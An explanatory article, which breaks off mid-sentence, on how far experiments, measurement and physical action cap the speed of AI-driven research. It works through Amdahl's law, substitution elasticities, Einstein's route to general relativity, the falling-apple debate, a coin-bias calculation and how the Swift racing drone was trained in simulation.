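# How far experiments, sensing and action limit the speed of AI, and what simulation-trained robots show

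## What does it mean for the world, rather than thought, to limit an AI's speed?

The speed of an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means the speed of its computation, measured in reasoning steps per second. How quickly it finishes a task can also depend on events outside the computer. A program that designs a drug in a minute still has to wait for cells to grow in a dish, and one that plans a flight in a millisecond still has to wait for the aircraft to fly. A real-world step is a part of a task whose length depends on something like a reaction, a flight or a trial rather than on thinking. Researchers disagree about how much real-world steps limit the pace at which fast-thinking machines could advance science, industry and AI itself, and much of the disagreement involves a few ideas from computer engineering and economics.

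Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish three limits in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is how fast a system can act. A cook who knows a recipe by heart still has to chop the onions. The second is how fast it can take in information. Someone taking their temperature has to wait for the thermometer reading to settle. The third is how long its plans take to play out. A gardener may need only an afternoon to work out a better way to prune an apple tree, but she won't learn whether it was better until the autumn.

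These limits call for different remedies. A second cook speeds up the chopping and an electronic thermometer gives its reading in seconds, but little speeds up the apple tree. Yudkowsky and Soares think the overall constraint is much weaker than it looks, because a good enough thinker needs fewer experiments.

Some work has no real-world steps. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) points to pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, where a computer can store the problem and the candidate answers and run the decisive check. His example is the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the network with the most nodes in which no node has more than a given number of links and no two nodes are more than a given number of steps apart. Mathematicians keep a shared table of the records for 126 versions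 of the problem. By 7 October 2026, its log listed 192 replaced records for that year, spread over 80 versions. The rise coincides with the arrival of AI systems that search for such networks, though DeBardeleben cautions that the older log is incomplete and that the count does not prove AI caused the rise.

In other cases, an AI needs a measurement that nobody has made, and computation cannot supply it. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, simulations cut these to forty, the programme picks six to synthesise, and the instrument schedule has room for two. Computation has ruled out nearly all the candidates, and access to the instrument now limits how fast the search can go.

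### Amdahl's law

The usual way to quantify this limit comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against building machines from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on housekeeping, the moving and managing of data, which seemed to require doing one step after another. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to reduce it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors it had.

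Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, gives the formula that now bears his name:

speed-up = 1 / (s + p/N)

Here s is the share of the original time that an improvement does not affect, p is the remaining share (so s + p = 1), and N is how many times faster that remaining share becomes. As N grows without limit, p/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/s.

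Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with a three-hour shopping trip, in which riding a horse to the shop and back takes two hours and picking out groceries takes one. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, making the trip only 2.5 times faster. A vehicle that arrived instantly would still leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times faster.

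The same arithmetic applies to research, with thinking in the place of travel. If a project spends half its time on thought and half on waiting for experiments, speeding up thought a thousandfold makes the whole project just under twice as fast. If waiting takes up only 1% of the time, the project becomes about 91 times as fast. When the share of time spent waiting, s, is small, the speedup depends heavily on its exact value, but nobody knows s with much precision for a research field.

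The cap from Amdahl's formula can also mislead, because the formula holds the size of the task fixed. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three engineering problems in which the sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8%. By Amdahl's formula, the machine should have been about 110 to 200 times as fast as one processor. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times, which it got by giving the machine bigger problems. Users with more computing power choose a finer grid or more time steps, so the parallel part grows while the sequential part hardly does. Similarly, a fast-thinking scientist could weigh a thousand designs before each experiment where a colleague weighs one. But Gustafson's measure compares the machine's time on the larger problem with the time one processor would have needed for that same problem, and enlarging the problem does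 not answer a fixed question any sooner.

A more serious weakness is that the law holds the length of the slow step fixed. A shopper with plenty of time to think might shorten the hour in the shop by writing a list in the order of the aisles, or by looking in the pantry and finding half the items already there. If the hour shrinks to twenty minutes, the trip by car takes 32 minutes and the gain is 5.6-fold. This exceeds the supposed maximum of three, which applied only to trips with a full hour in the shop. Amdahl acknowledged a similar possibility in his own field, where designers had overcome a series of obstacles that had looked hard beforehand.

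### How far thought can replace experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), to measure how readily one input can replace another. *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (Bergstrom, 2015) defines it through prices. If thought becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a research group that wants the most for its money will raise its ratio of thought to experiments by about σ%. σ is high if the group can easily replace experiments with thought, and close to zero if each idea needs a fixed number of experiments.

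Assume that σ stays the same whatever the quantities, and give the two inputs equal weight. Output then follows what economists call a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = (½·T^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the rate of progress, T the amount of thought and E the amount of experiment, all starting at 1. If T rises to 1,000 while E stays at 1, the effect on Y depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The bracket is then half of one-thousandth plus a half, or 0.5005, and its reciprocal is almost exactly 2, so progress roughly doubles. When σ is 2, ρ is ½. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so the bracket is half of that plus a half, or about 16.3. Its square is about 266, so progress is about 266 times as fast as at the start.

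| Elasticity σ | Progress with 1,000 times the thought | Ceiling with unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | none |

The first row is equivalent to Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the CES function is a harmonic mean, as Bergstrom points out, like the average speed of a round trip with a different speed each way. Replacing the two equal weights of one half with s and p gives Amdahl's formula exactly. Anyone who applies the law to science therefore implicitly assumes an elasticity of 0.5.

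Much of the dispute about fast AI progress is over which row is right, and for which tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) places the economy as a whole below 1 because of "weak links": even if every task but one had infinite output, the remaining task would limit total output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' far larger ones mainly to this belief about weak links. For AI research the question is open, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) presents both positions. One is that more thought can substitute for more experiments if it goes into choosing and designing them better. The other is that ideas eventually have to be tested, and the decisive tests may need a great deal of computing power.

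*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the middle case, combining thought with physical labour and equipment at an elasticity of exactly 1 (the Cobb–Douglas form). It gives thought a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70% of American spending on research and development. A thousandfold rise in thought then raises effective research effort about 126-fold, compared with 32-fold if the weights were equal. The result therefore depends on the weights as well as the elasticity, and labour's share of spending is only a rough stand-in for the weight of thought, since some research labour is physical and AI might take over some of the work that the other 30% now pays for.

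σ should not be treated as a fixed constant. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) observes that economists often estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A thousandfold rise in thought lies far outside that range. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. They tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps, as Jones suggested in 2003, because producers need time to find methods that make good use of whatever has become plentiful. If that explanation is right, a laboratory that suddenly had much more thought available would begin near the top of the table and move down it as it reorganised its work. How quickly it moved would depend partly on real-world steps, since a new method may need new instruments.

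### Caps, slowdowns and waiting in line

A bottleneck in the everyday sense can either cap progress or slow it, and the two lead to very different futures. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress is capped. The first thousandfold increase in thought doubles progress, and the next millionfold increase adds a tenth of one per cent. At an elasticity of 1, every thousandfold increase multiplies progress by 32, so progress falls further and further behind thought but keeps speeding up.

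A cap on the pace of progress can also be high. With σ at 0.91, the ceiling is 1,024 times the present pace, and a thousandfold increase in thought raises the pace only 18-fold, so the ceiling has little effect until thought has grown much further. Even at a ceiling of 32 times the present pace, a decade of progress would take less than four months. It is therefore much easier to show that experiments must eventually limit an AI system than to show that they would limit it soon. A fixed delay, by contrast, would postpone the acceleration without making it smaller. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows that a few years might pass before a rise in AI research effort leads to technological progress.

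More equipment shortens some kinds of waiting but not others. Suppose a laboratory is testing a hundred compounds, and each needs a week in an incubator. With one incubator the work takes nearly two years, and with a hundred it takes a week. Adding more incubators won't bring it below a week. It also won't help much when each test depends on the result of the one before, because ten rounds will still take ten weeks.

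A laboratory can get around the second problem by running at the outset every test that any sequence of results might call for, then using only the results it needs. If each test has two possible results, ten rounds require 1,023 tests in one week instead of ten tests in ten weeks, and each further round roughly doubles the number of tests. Good predictions reduce the number, because the laboratory can leave out tests that it has strong reason to think it will not need. The method fails where a later test needs the physical product of an earlier one, such as a cell line or a crystal. It also requires spare equipment, which many fields lack. DeBardeleben notes that accelerators have finite beam time and telescopes have limited observing schedules.

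### Why robots trained in simulation are a test case

Robotics is a good test of whether computation can replace a real-world step, because engineers have found a way to move a robot's practice into a computer. A simulator is a program that computes how a physical system would respond to actions, often faster than real time. A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into its next action. In reinforcement learning, a training program improves the policy by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, such as a point for each gate a drone flies through and a penalty for a crash. One cycle of observation, action and result is called an environment interaction. Sample efficiency describes how few interactions a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to a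 physical machine.

Suppose a skill takes a thousand hours of practice. A physical robot would need about six weeks without a pause, and someone to pick it up each time it fell. A computer running a hundred simulated copies, each at ten times real time, finishes the same thousand hours in one hour. The learner still uses a thousand hours of experience, so it is no more sample-efficient, but nearly all of that experience now requires computation instead of physical time. Amdahl's law does not account for this kind of substitution.

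An engineer can then check in an afternoon whether the substitution worked. If the sim-to-real gap is large, the simulated hours helped little and the robot has to go back to practising on the floor. If it is small, computation did replace physical practice, at least for that task. The best-known success is Swift, a racing drone that learned in simulation and went on to beat human champions. Even so, a simulator is only as good as the measurements behind it, such as how a motor responds or how air drags on a frame, and somebody has to make those on real equipment. Once the drone is in the air, all three limits apply to it again, because its motors can push only so hard, its camera images take time to arrive, and each lap happens in real time.

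## How much can be worked out from data already in hand?

To support their view that a good enough thinker needs fewer experiments, Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways of trading thought for tests in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*:

- think for longer and find that earlier observations already contain the answer
- find a faster test that is about as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel and combine the results
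- run several tests at once and untangle the complicated data afterwards
- build something that does the experiments faster, such as a single bacterium engineered to make every drug on a list
- take the ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true

Four of these make testing quicker or cheaper, and how much they help depends on the laboratory. Rereading old observations and building for every guess are more ambitious, because they are meant to remove the need for a test.

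Engineers already think harder when testing is expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare software, which programmers change and rerun constantly, with space probes, where a failed trial can destroy a spacecraft. Probe designers spend far longer getting the design right, and they fit general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth, so that they can try new experiments without a new launch. But they still test the hardware physically before launch, on vibration tables and in vacuum chambers.

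### Einstein and the eclipse

The main historical case in the supplement is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that no one tested the theory on new data for eight years. In 1919, Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised expeditions to photograph stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and measure how far the Sun's gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait didn't delay any real progress, because the theory had already explained an old puzzle about the planet Mercury. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

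Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit is a strong example of a result worked out from existing data. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift, but by the figures of the time about 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5, remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) recounts how Einstein showed on 18 November 1915 that his new theory predicted an additional 43 arcseconds per century. He needed no new observation, because astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century.

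Whether old evidence can support a new theory has troubled philosophers. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, sets out a difficulty raised by Clark Glymour. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after evidence e as

P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

If everyone already knows the evidence e, then P(e) and P(e | T) both equal 1, and e does not change the probability of theory T. Yet physicists did become more confident in Einstein's theory. Bas van Fraassen answers that in 1915 they learned that the theory yields the known figure for Mercury's orbit. Weinstein finds this reasonable, though she thinks the problem persists. If van Fraassen is right, a calculation can justify more confidence in a theory without any new measurement, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires. There is still a danger that a theorist will adjust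 the theory until it fits. Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's orbit, but he told the mathematician David Hilbert that the result followed without any special hypotheses.

The "eight years" are harder to defend. They run from 1911, when Einstein wrongly predicted that light grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. His theory of November 1915 doubled the figure to about 1.7, and astronomers tested that theory three and a half years later, during the 1919 eclipse.

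Astronomers spent much of the interval trying to test the earlier figure, and *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (Crispino and Paolantonio, 2020) describes what went wrong. Erwin Freundlich, an astronomer in Berlin, began with existing photographs from the Lick Observatory in California, taken during eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908. Those from 1908 alone showed several hundred star images. Charles Perrine had taken the photographs to look for planets inside Mercury's orbit, and he warned Freundlich that the fields were too small, the exposures too short and the Sun too far from the centre of the plates. Freundlich studied copies anyway but could conclude nothing about the bending of light.

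Perrine then took an expedition to Brazil for the eclipse of October 1912, but it rained for more than four days. In August 1914 three teams went to the Russian Empire. War broke out before the eclipse, and the Russians interned Freundlich. Perrine's team photographed the Sun through cloud but could not measure any star positions, and the Lick team saw only cloud. According to *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019), the Argentine and American instruments had to stay in Russia for the rest of the war, which hampered an attempt to observe the 1916 eclipse in Venezuela. Faster thinking would not have prevented the bad weather or the war.

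If Freundlich had succeeded, he would probably have found about twice the bending that Einstein predicted. *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026) quotes a letter that Einstein wrote to a friend before the expedition, saying that he no longer doubted "the correctness of the whole system", whether or not the observation succeeded. That system was a draft theory from 1913, which he abandoned in the autumn of 1915. His confidence was therefore poor evidence that his equations were right, and he could have learned that they were wrong a year earlier from an eclipse photograph.

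Existing data could also have shown Einstein that his draft theory was wrong. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what the theory implied for Mercury's orbit, and it gave only 18 of the missing arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and carried on with the theory. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational, since some additional effect might have supplied the rest, though the ones he and Besso tried did not. The Sun's rotation, for example, gave a correction that was far too small and in the wrong direction.

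Einstein finally changed his mind because he found a mistake in his own algebra. Weinstein explains that Einstein wanted his equations to hold in a rotating frame, and that in 1913 he made several slips, including a wrong sign, which convinced him they did. He found the error when he repeated the calculation in 1915, and concluded that the Mercury result suffered from the same fault. For his new equations, he returned to a mathematical expression he had considered in 1912 but dropped because he could not see how it reduced to Newton's law for weak gravity.

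This history supports Yudkowsky and Soares better than their own version of it does, because the detour from 1912 to 1915 came largely from errors of reasoning. A more careful thinker with the same observations might have avoided most of it. But the history also weakens their suggestion that good thinkers can do without the test. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory in which gravity did not bend light. Neither his theory nor Einstein's draft explained Mercury's orbit, so the orbit gave no reason to prefer one over the other. A clear view of the 1914 eclipse could have ruled out both.

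Old observations also took time to collect. Mercury's orbit was useful in 1915 because astronomers had already measured it precisely over a long period, for other reasons. The Lick photographs were useless because the photographer had taken them for a different purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a faster civilisation would have tested relativity sooner, for example by building telescopes to look for the effects of black holes or by comparing clocks on satellites. They say the clock comparison would take less than a day, but a civilisation without satellites would have to build rockets first.

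### Building for every possibility

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Global Positioning System (GPS) as an example of a device that works whether or not a theory is correct. General relativity implies that clocks run faster where gravity is weaker. The satellite's speed partly offsets this effect, so a GPS clock gains about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. They write that the satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

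According to the usual history of GPS, in 1977 the engineers of a test satellite called NTS-2 fitted its atomic clock with a correction for relativity that they could turn on after launch. They let the clock run uncorrected for about twenty days, found that its rate agreed with the prediction to within about 1%, and turned the correction on. This design let them launch before settling whether the correction was needed. They still had to measure the clock's rate to decide whether to turn the correction on, but doing so after launch caused very little delay.

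This method suits a question with few possible answers, each of which is easy to allow for. Ten independent unknowns need only ten switches. But if the unknowns interact, so that each combination needs a different design, ten unknowns with ten possible values each give ten billion designs. The list of answers must also include the right one. An engineer in 1914 who allowed for Nordström's prediction that light would not bend and Einstein's prediction of 0.83 arcseconds would have covered both theories under discussion and missed the right answer. A dial that covers a continuous range is safer than a switch, but someone then has to take a measurement to set it.

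### Three frames of a falling apple

Einstein had centuries of astronomy to draw on, but Yudkowsky has long argued that a much better reasoner could manage with much less. His *That Alien Message* (2008) combines a short story with an argument. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends Earth one bit of data a second. After about a month and a half, the humans have 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a picture. They spend ten years analysing it and are left with two theories. The picture may show objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of a second picture then fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automata. Eventually the humans work out the physics of the senders' world and take control of it before the senders,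 who live far more slowly, notice anything.

Yudkowsky draws a claim about real physics from this. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He accepts that, in theory, one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes at least 20 bits. But a single webcam image contains millions of bits, and he argues that human scientists come nowhere near using all the information they receive.

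The humans in the story do need new data, though. A planet of very clever people could not choose between the two theories in ten years of thought, but could with about two minutes of further flickering. They also sensibly use old data in place of some new data, by showing students only the first 32 of the picture's 256 rows and checking how well the students' theories predict the rest. This guards against the hindsight that Yudkowsky and Soares complain of, provided that the theorist has not seen the data held back.

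A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He grants that the first few frames would reveal a great deal. The shifting patches of colour would suggest solid, three-dimensional objects, and a third frame would show that motion can speed up. Later frames would mostly repeat what the earlier ones contained.

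titotal's main objection is that the frames don't record the quantities on which the theories differ. Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other, but at half a metre apart the pull is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. On camera, the apples fall side by side without visibly drawing together. Many explanations fit this, such as the ground exerting a constant force on everything or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. The correct one requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal adds that his two example pictures, of an apple and of grass, were computer graphics made without either law of gravity.

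One commenter on the post asked why Newton's law should be the default. General relativity predicts almost the same fall, so the apple's fall is not evidence for one theory over the other, and the equations of general relativity are short in the right mathematics, though laborious to solve. titotal agreed that Einstein's theory is a natural choice for someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but replied that three pictures would not supply that knowledge. Another commenter pointed out that a hypothesis about the pictures also has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet, which takes far more information than the laws of gravity.

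Much of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal argues against the idea that a superintelligence would give the right laws a high probability, while Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses it considered. This weaker claim may well be true, since a mind that explored enough mathematics would come across the equations anyway. But it is less useful, because a machine that has the right theory on a long list, with nothing to favour it, still has to find the observation that picks it out. The case is also extreme, as titotal says, because a real AI would start with far more than three frames of video. Any system that has read a physics textbook already has both Newtonian gravity and general relativity.

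### Hands-on experience and the pinball table

A related dispute is whether skill has to come from practice. Some writers on AI argue that it doesn't, because a rule of thumb only describes which action tends to achieve a goal in a particular environment. Anyone who knew that environment completely could work out the rule without trying anything. For example, someone who has just learned noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good opening square because it lies on four of the eight winning lines. On this view, trial and error is one way of learning about the environment. It is often the easiest way, but it is useless where the first failure is fatal.

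One objection to this argument is that no intelligence could play a real pinball table at expert level on the first attempt if it had only a photograph of the table. The surface has small irregularities and the bumpers have worn unevenly, so the photograph does not show how the ball will bounce. The critic thought a clever player could learn this without thousands of practice games, by rolling the ball across the surface from several directions, hitting each bumper at a few angles and filming the results. The reply was that sensors could collect the same facts without any games.

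By this stage the two sides nearly agreed. Both accepted that somebody has to examine the table, and that intelligence greatly reduces how much examining it takes. They still disagreed about how much of technology resembles the table. The critic described the remaining question as whether a superintelligence could do five hundred years of research in five weeks or would need fifty years.

A law of nature holds everywhere, so evidence about it turns up in everything, and a good enough thinker may find it in observations that people made for other purposes. But the dents in a table are a local fact, different even between two tables from the same factory, and no one can work them out from physics or from other tables. Local facts sometimes leave traces in existing records, such as a repair log or an old film of a game, and a thinker can use those. Without such a trace, someone has to make a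 new observation, for example to learn how worn a particular bearing is or how a particular patient responds to a drug.

Measuring the pinball table has limits too. If each bounce multiplied a small error in the ball's position by five, ten bounces would multiply it by nearly ten million. A player deals with this by watching the ball and correcting its path with the flippers rather than predicting the whole game. Quick sensing and action can therefore replace some prediction, but the player can then go no faster than the ball.

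Proteins lie somewhere between the two. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and it found patterns in them that people had not managed to use. Its success suggests that other existing datasets may also contain answers that no one has worked out yet. But its predictions are sometimes wrong, and biologists still check important ones in the laboratory.

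In other cases, the only unknown is the result of a calculation. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal. The basic unit of salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If each electron is allowed a coarse grid of 1,000 positions, a full description needs 1,000^28, or 10^84, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations that need far fewer numbers, and better ones keep appearing, but for some properties that could in principle be calculated, it is still quicker to make the crystal and measure it.

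### How many tosses a biased coin needs

When the missing fact is a probability, statistics gives a fairly exact minimum for the amount of observing. Suppose a coin may be fair or may come up heads 51% of the time. After n tosses, the share of heads typically differs from its true value by about 0.5/√n, the standard deviation. An observer who wants to call a fair coin biased no more than 5% of the time, in either direction, must set the threshold 1.96 standard deviations away from one half. To catch the 51% coin 80% of the time, its expected share must lie a further 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. The gap of 0.01 must therefore equal 2.8 standard deviations:

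0.01 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 140 and n = 19,600

The number of tosses needed to tell a biased coin from a fair one is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their chances of landing heads. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time needs about 200 tosses, and one that lands heads 50.1% of the time needs about two million.

A cleverer observer can manage with somewhat fewer tosses. If the coin can only be fair or biased towards heads, about 15,500 tosses give the same error rates. Someone who checks after every toss, and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs fewer than 10,000 on average. Beyond that, more intelligence doesn't help, because the tosses don't contain enough information. Each toss is one bit of data in Yudkowsky's sense, but most of that bit is chance, and on average it supplies only about 0.0003 bits of evidence about which coin is in use.

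An observer who understood how the coin's shape affects the toss might find the bias in minutes, using a precise scale or a scan of the coin. That one strong observation would replace thousands of weak ones. Choosing it would take thought, but the observer would still have to make the measurement. If tossing is the only way, 19,600 tosses at five seconds each take about 27 hours, however fast the observer thinks.

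## How did a drone learn in simulation to race human champions?

Swift, a drone system from the University of Zurich and Intel, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in June 2022. Its designers could take the simulator's equations of motion from a textbook, but they had to measure properties specific to the drone, such as its frame's drag and its camera's errors. These measurements took little flying, though more than the 50 seconds used for the final correction.

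### The race

In first-person-view drone racing, each pilot steers a drone by remote control through a course of gates, wearing a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. The drones can exceed 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a course designed by a professional pilot, with seven square gates in a space 30 by 30 metres and 8 metres high. A lap was 75 metres, and the winner was the first to fly three laps through all the gates in order. The hardest part was the Split-S, in which the drone rolls upside down and dives through a half-loop. The races took place in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's press release *Challenge Accepted*.

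The human pilots were Alex Vanover, the 2019 world champion of the Drone Racing League; Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. Each had a week to practise on the course. Their drones had the same shape and propulsion as Swift, and carried ballast to match the weight of its tracking camera and small computer. Each drone weighed 870 grams and could produce thrust of about four times its weight.

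During the races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer, which was its main advance on earlier systems. At AlphaPilot, a 2019 competition for autonomous drones, the best two teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the track. Later systems came close to expert pilots, but unlike human pilots they relied on motion capture, in which fixed cameras around the room measure the drone's position almost exactly.

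### From camera image to motor command

Swift uses a perception system, which estimates where the drone is and how it is moving, and a control policy, which chooses the next command. The perception system starts with visual–inertial odometry, which combines video with acceleration and rotation readings from an inertial measurement unit to estimate the drone's position, velocity and orientation 100 times a second.

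Odometry works by adding up small movements, so small errors add up too. An uncorrected constant error of 0.1 m/s² in the measured acceleration would put the estimated position off by 5 metres after ten seconds. Video normally limits this drift, because the software can track fixed features of the room from one image to the next. At racing speed the images blur, and the software loses track of many of those features.

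The gates provide a second check on position. A neural network called the gate detector finds the corners of each gate in the camera image 30 times a second. Swift's software uses these corners and a map of the track to calculate where the drone is.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, combines the two sources. It keeps a running estimate of how far the odometry has drifted and subtracts that amount from the odometry's position. Whenever the detector finds a gate, the filter updates its estimate. In one dimension, the update is

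new drift = old drift + K × (drift implied by the gate − old drift), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the old estimate and R is the variance of the gate measurement. Suppose the old estimate of drift is 0.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the gate measurement gives 0.7 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. K is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9, and the new estimate is 0.65 metres. If the gate is far away and the measurement's standard deviation is 0.6 metres, K falls to 0.2 and the new estimate is only 0.3 metres. Swift estimates R by shifting the detected gate corners slightly, 20 times, and checking how much the calculated position changes.

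The control policy then receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and four repeat the previous command. It returns four numbers, which set the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes, the same quantities that human pilots control. An ordinary flight controller running the open-source firmware Betaflight turns these commands into signals for the motors.

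The policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 nodes and about 21,000 adjustable weights. It can be this small because it never has to interpret an image. De Croon (2023) notes in *Drone-racing champions outpaced by AI*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the simulator therefore does not have to draw realistic pictures of a hangar. This makes it much faster and removes many of the ways it could differ from reality, provided that the drone's estimate of its own state is good.

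### The reward

In the simulator, the policy earned a reward at every time step, made up of three terms and a penalty:

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | λ₁ × (previous distance to next gate − current distance) | Fly towards the next gate |
| View | λ₂ × exp(λ₃ × δ⁴) | Keep the camera pointing at the next gate |
| Commands | λ₄ × (commanded rotation rate) + λ₅ × (change in command)² | Fly smoothly |
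| Crash | −5 | Avoid the gates and the ground, and stay on the course |

The λs are fixed weights, and δ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the centre of the next gate. λ₃ is negative, so the view reward shrinks as the angle grows. λ₄ and λ₅ are also negative, so jerky flying lowers the total reward.

The progress term rewards speed only indirectly. A drone that starts 10 metres from a gate gets a total of 10λ₁ for reaching it, however long it takes, because the intermediate distances cancel out of the sum. But each practice flight lasts at most 1,500 steps, so a faster drone gets through more gates and receives more reward. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the flight, so the drone also loses whatever it would have collected in the remaining steps.

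The view term helps the perception system, since a drone that can see the next gate can estimate its position better. Because of the fourth power, small angles reduce the reward only slightly and large ones reduce it much more. Doubling the angle multiplies δ⁴ by 16. The reward doesn't specify a racing line. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a flight, so the policy can give up some immediate progress to exit a turn faster.

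### Training in the simulator

A hundred simulated drones practised in parallel. Each flight began at a randomly chosen gate, with the drone in a slightly altered copy of its state when an earlier flight passed that gate. This gave the policy practice on the whole course from the beginning of training. If every flight had begun at the starting podium, an unskilled policy would have kept crashing near the first gate and seldom reached the last.

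The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second neural network to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. When an action turns out better than predicted, the algorithm makes the policy more likely to repeat it, but limits how much any one update can change the policy. During training, the second network received the simulated drone's exact position, velocity and orientation. A real drone doesn't have these exact values, but it doesn't need them because it runs only the policy.

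The policy trained for 100 million steps in simulation, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation with one graphics card. At 1,500 steps each, that is at least 67,000 practice flights. New Hampshire Public Radio's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023) equates this practice to 23 days in the air.

Practice on this scale is only useful if the simulated drone behaves like the real one. Part of the simulator used standard physics, such as the rule that a propeller's lift grows with the square of its speed. Air resistance and related effects are hard to derive from first principles, so the team chose a formula with terms for the drone's velocity and motor speeds, then fitted the coefficients to motion-capture data from real flights, some of them on the race track. The simulator also modelled the battery, whose falling voltage slows the motors, and reproduced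 the drone's Betaflight firmware closely enough to predict each motor command to within 1%.

### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

The team next looked for the simulator's remaining errors. They put the trained policy on a physical drone and flew three full races of three laps each, about 50 seconds in total. Motion capture gave the policy the drone's position, while the onboard sensors recorded their own readings. Comparing the two showed the perception system's error at each point, and comparing the drone's measured motion with the simulator's prediction showed the error in the simulated physics.

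The team turned each set of errors into a residual model, a correction that the simulator adds to its own output. For example, if the simulator predicts that a command will accelerate the drone at 20 m/s², but the real drone accelerates at only 18.5, the residual is −1.5 m/s². When a simulated drone later receives a similar command in a similar state, the simulator subtracts about 1.5 m/s² from its prediction.

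Kaufmann and colleagues modelled the physics residuals with nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the residuals from the five most similar moments among the 800 to 1,000 recorded samples. This simple method was good enough because the same state and command produced nearly the same physical error each time. However, it has little relevant data for states far from any that the drone visited in those 50 seconds.

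Perception errors varied from flight to flight, even at the same place on the track, so an average would have hidden much of the problem. Here the team used Gaussian processes, which represent an unknown quantity as a range of plausible smooth curves, each with its own probability. The method assumes that similar states have similar errors. In its simplest form, the correlation between the errors in two states is

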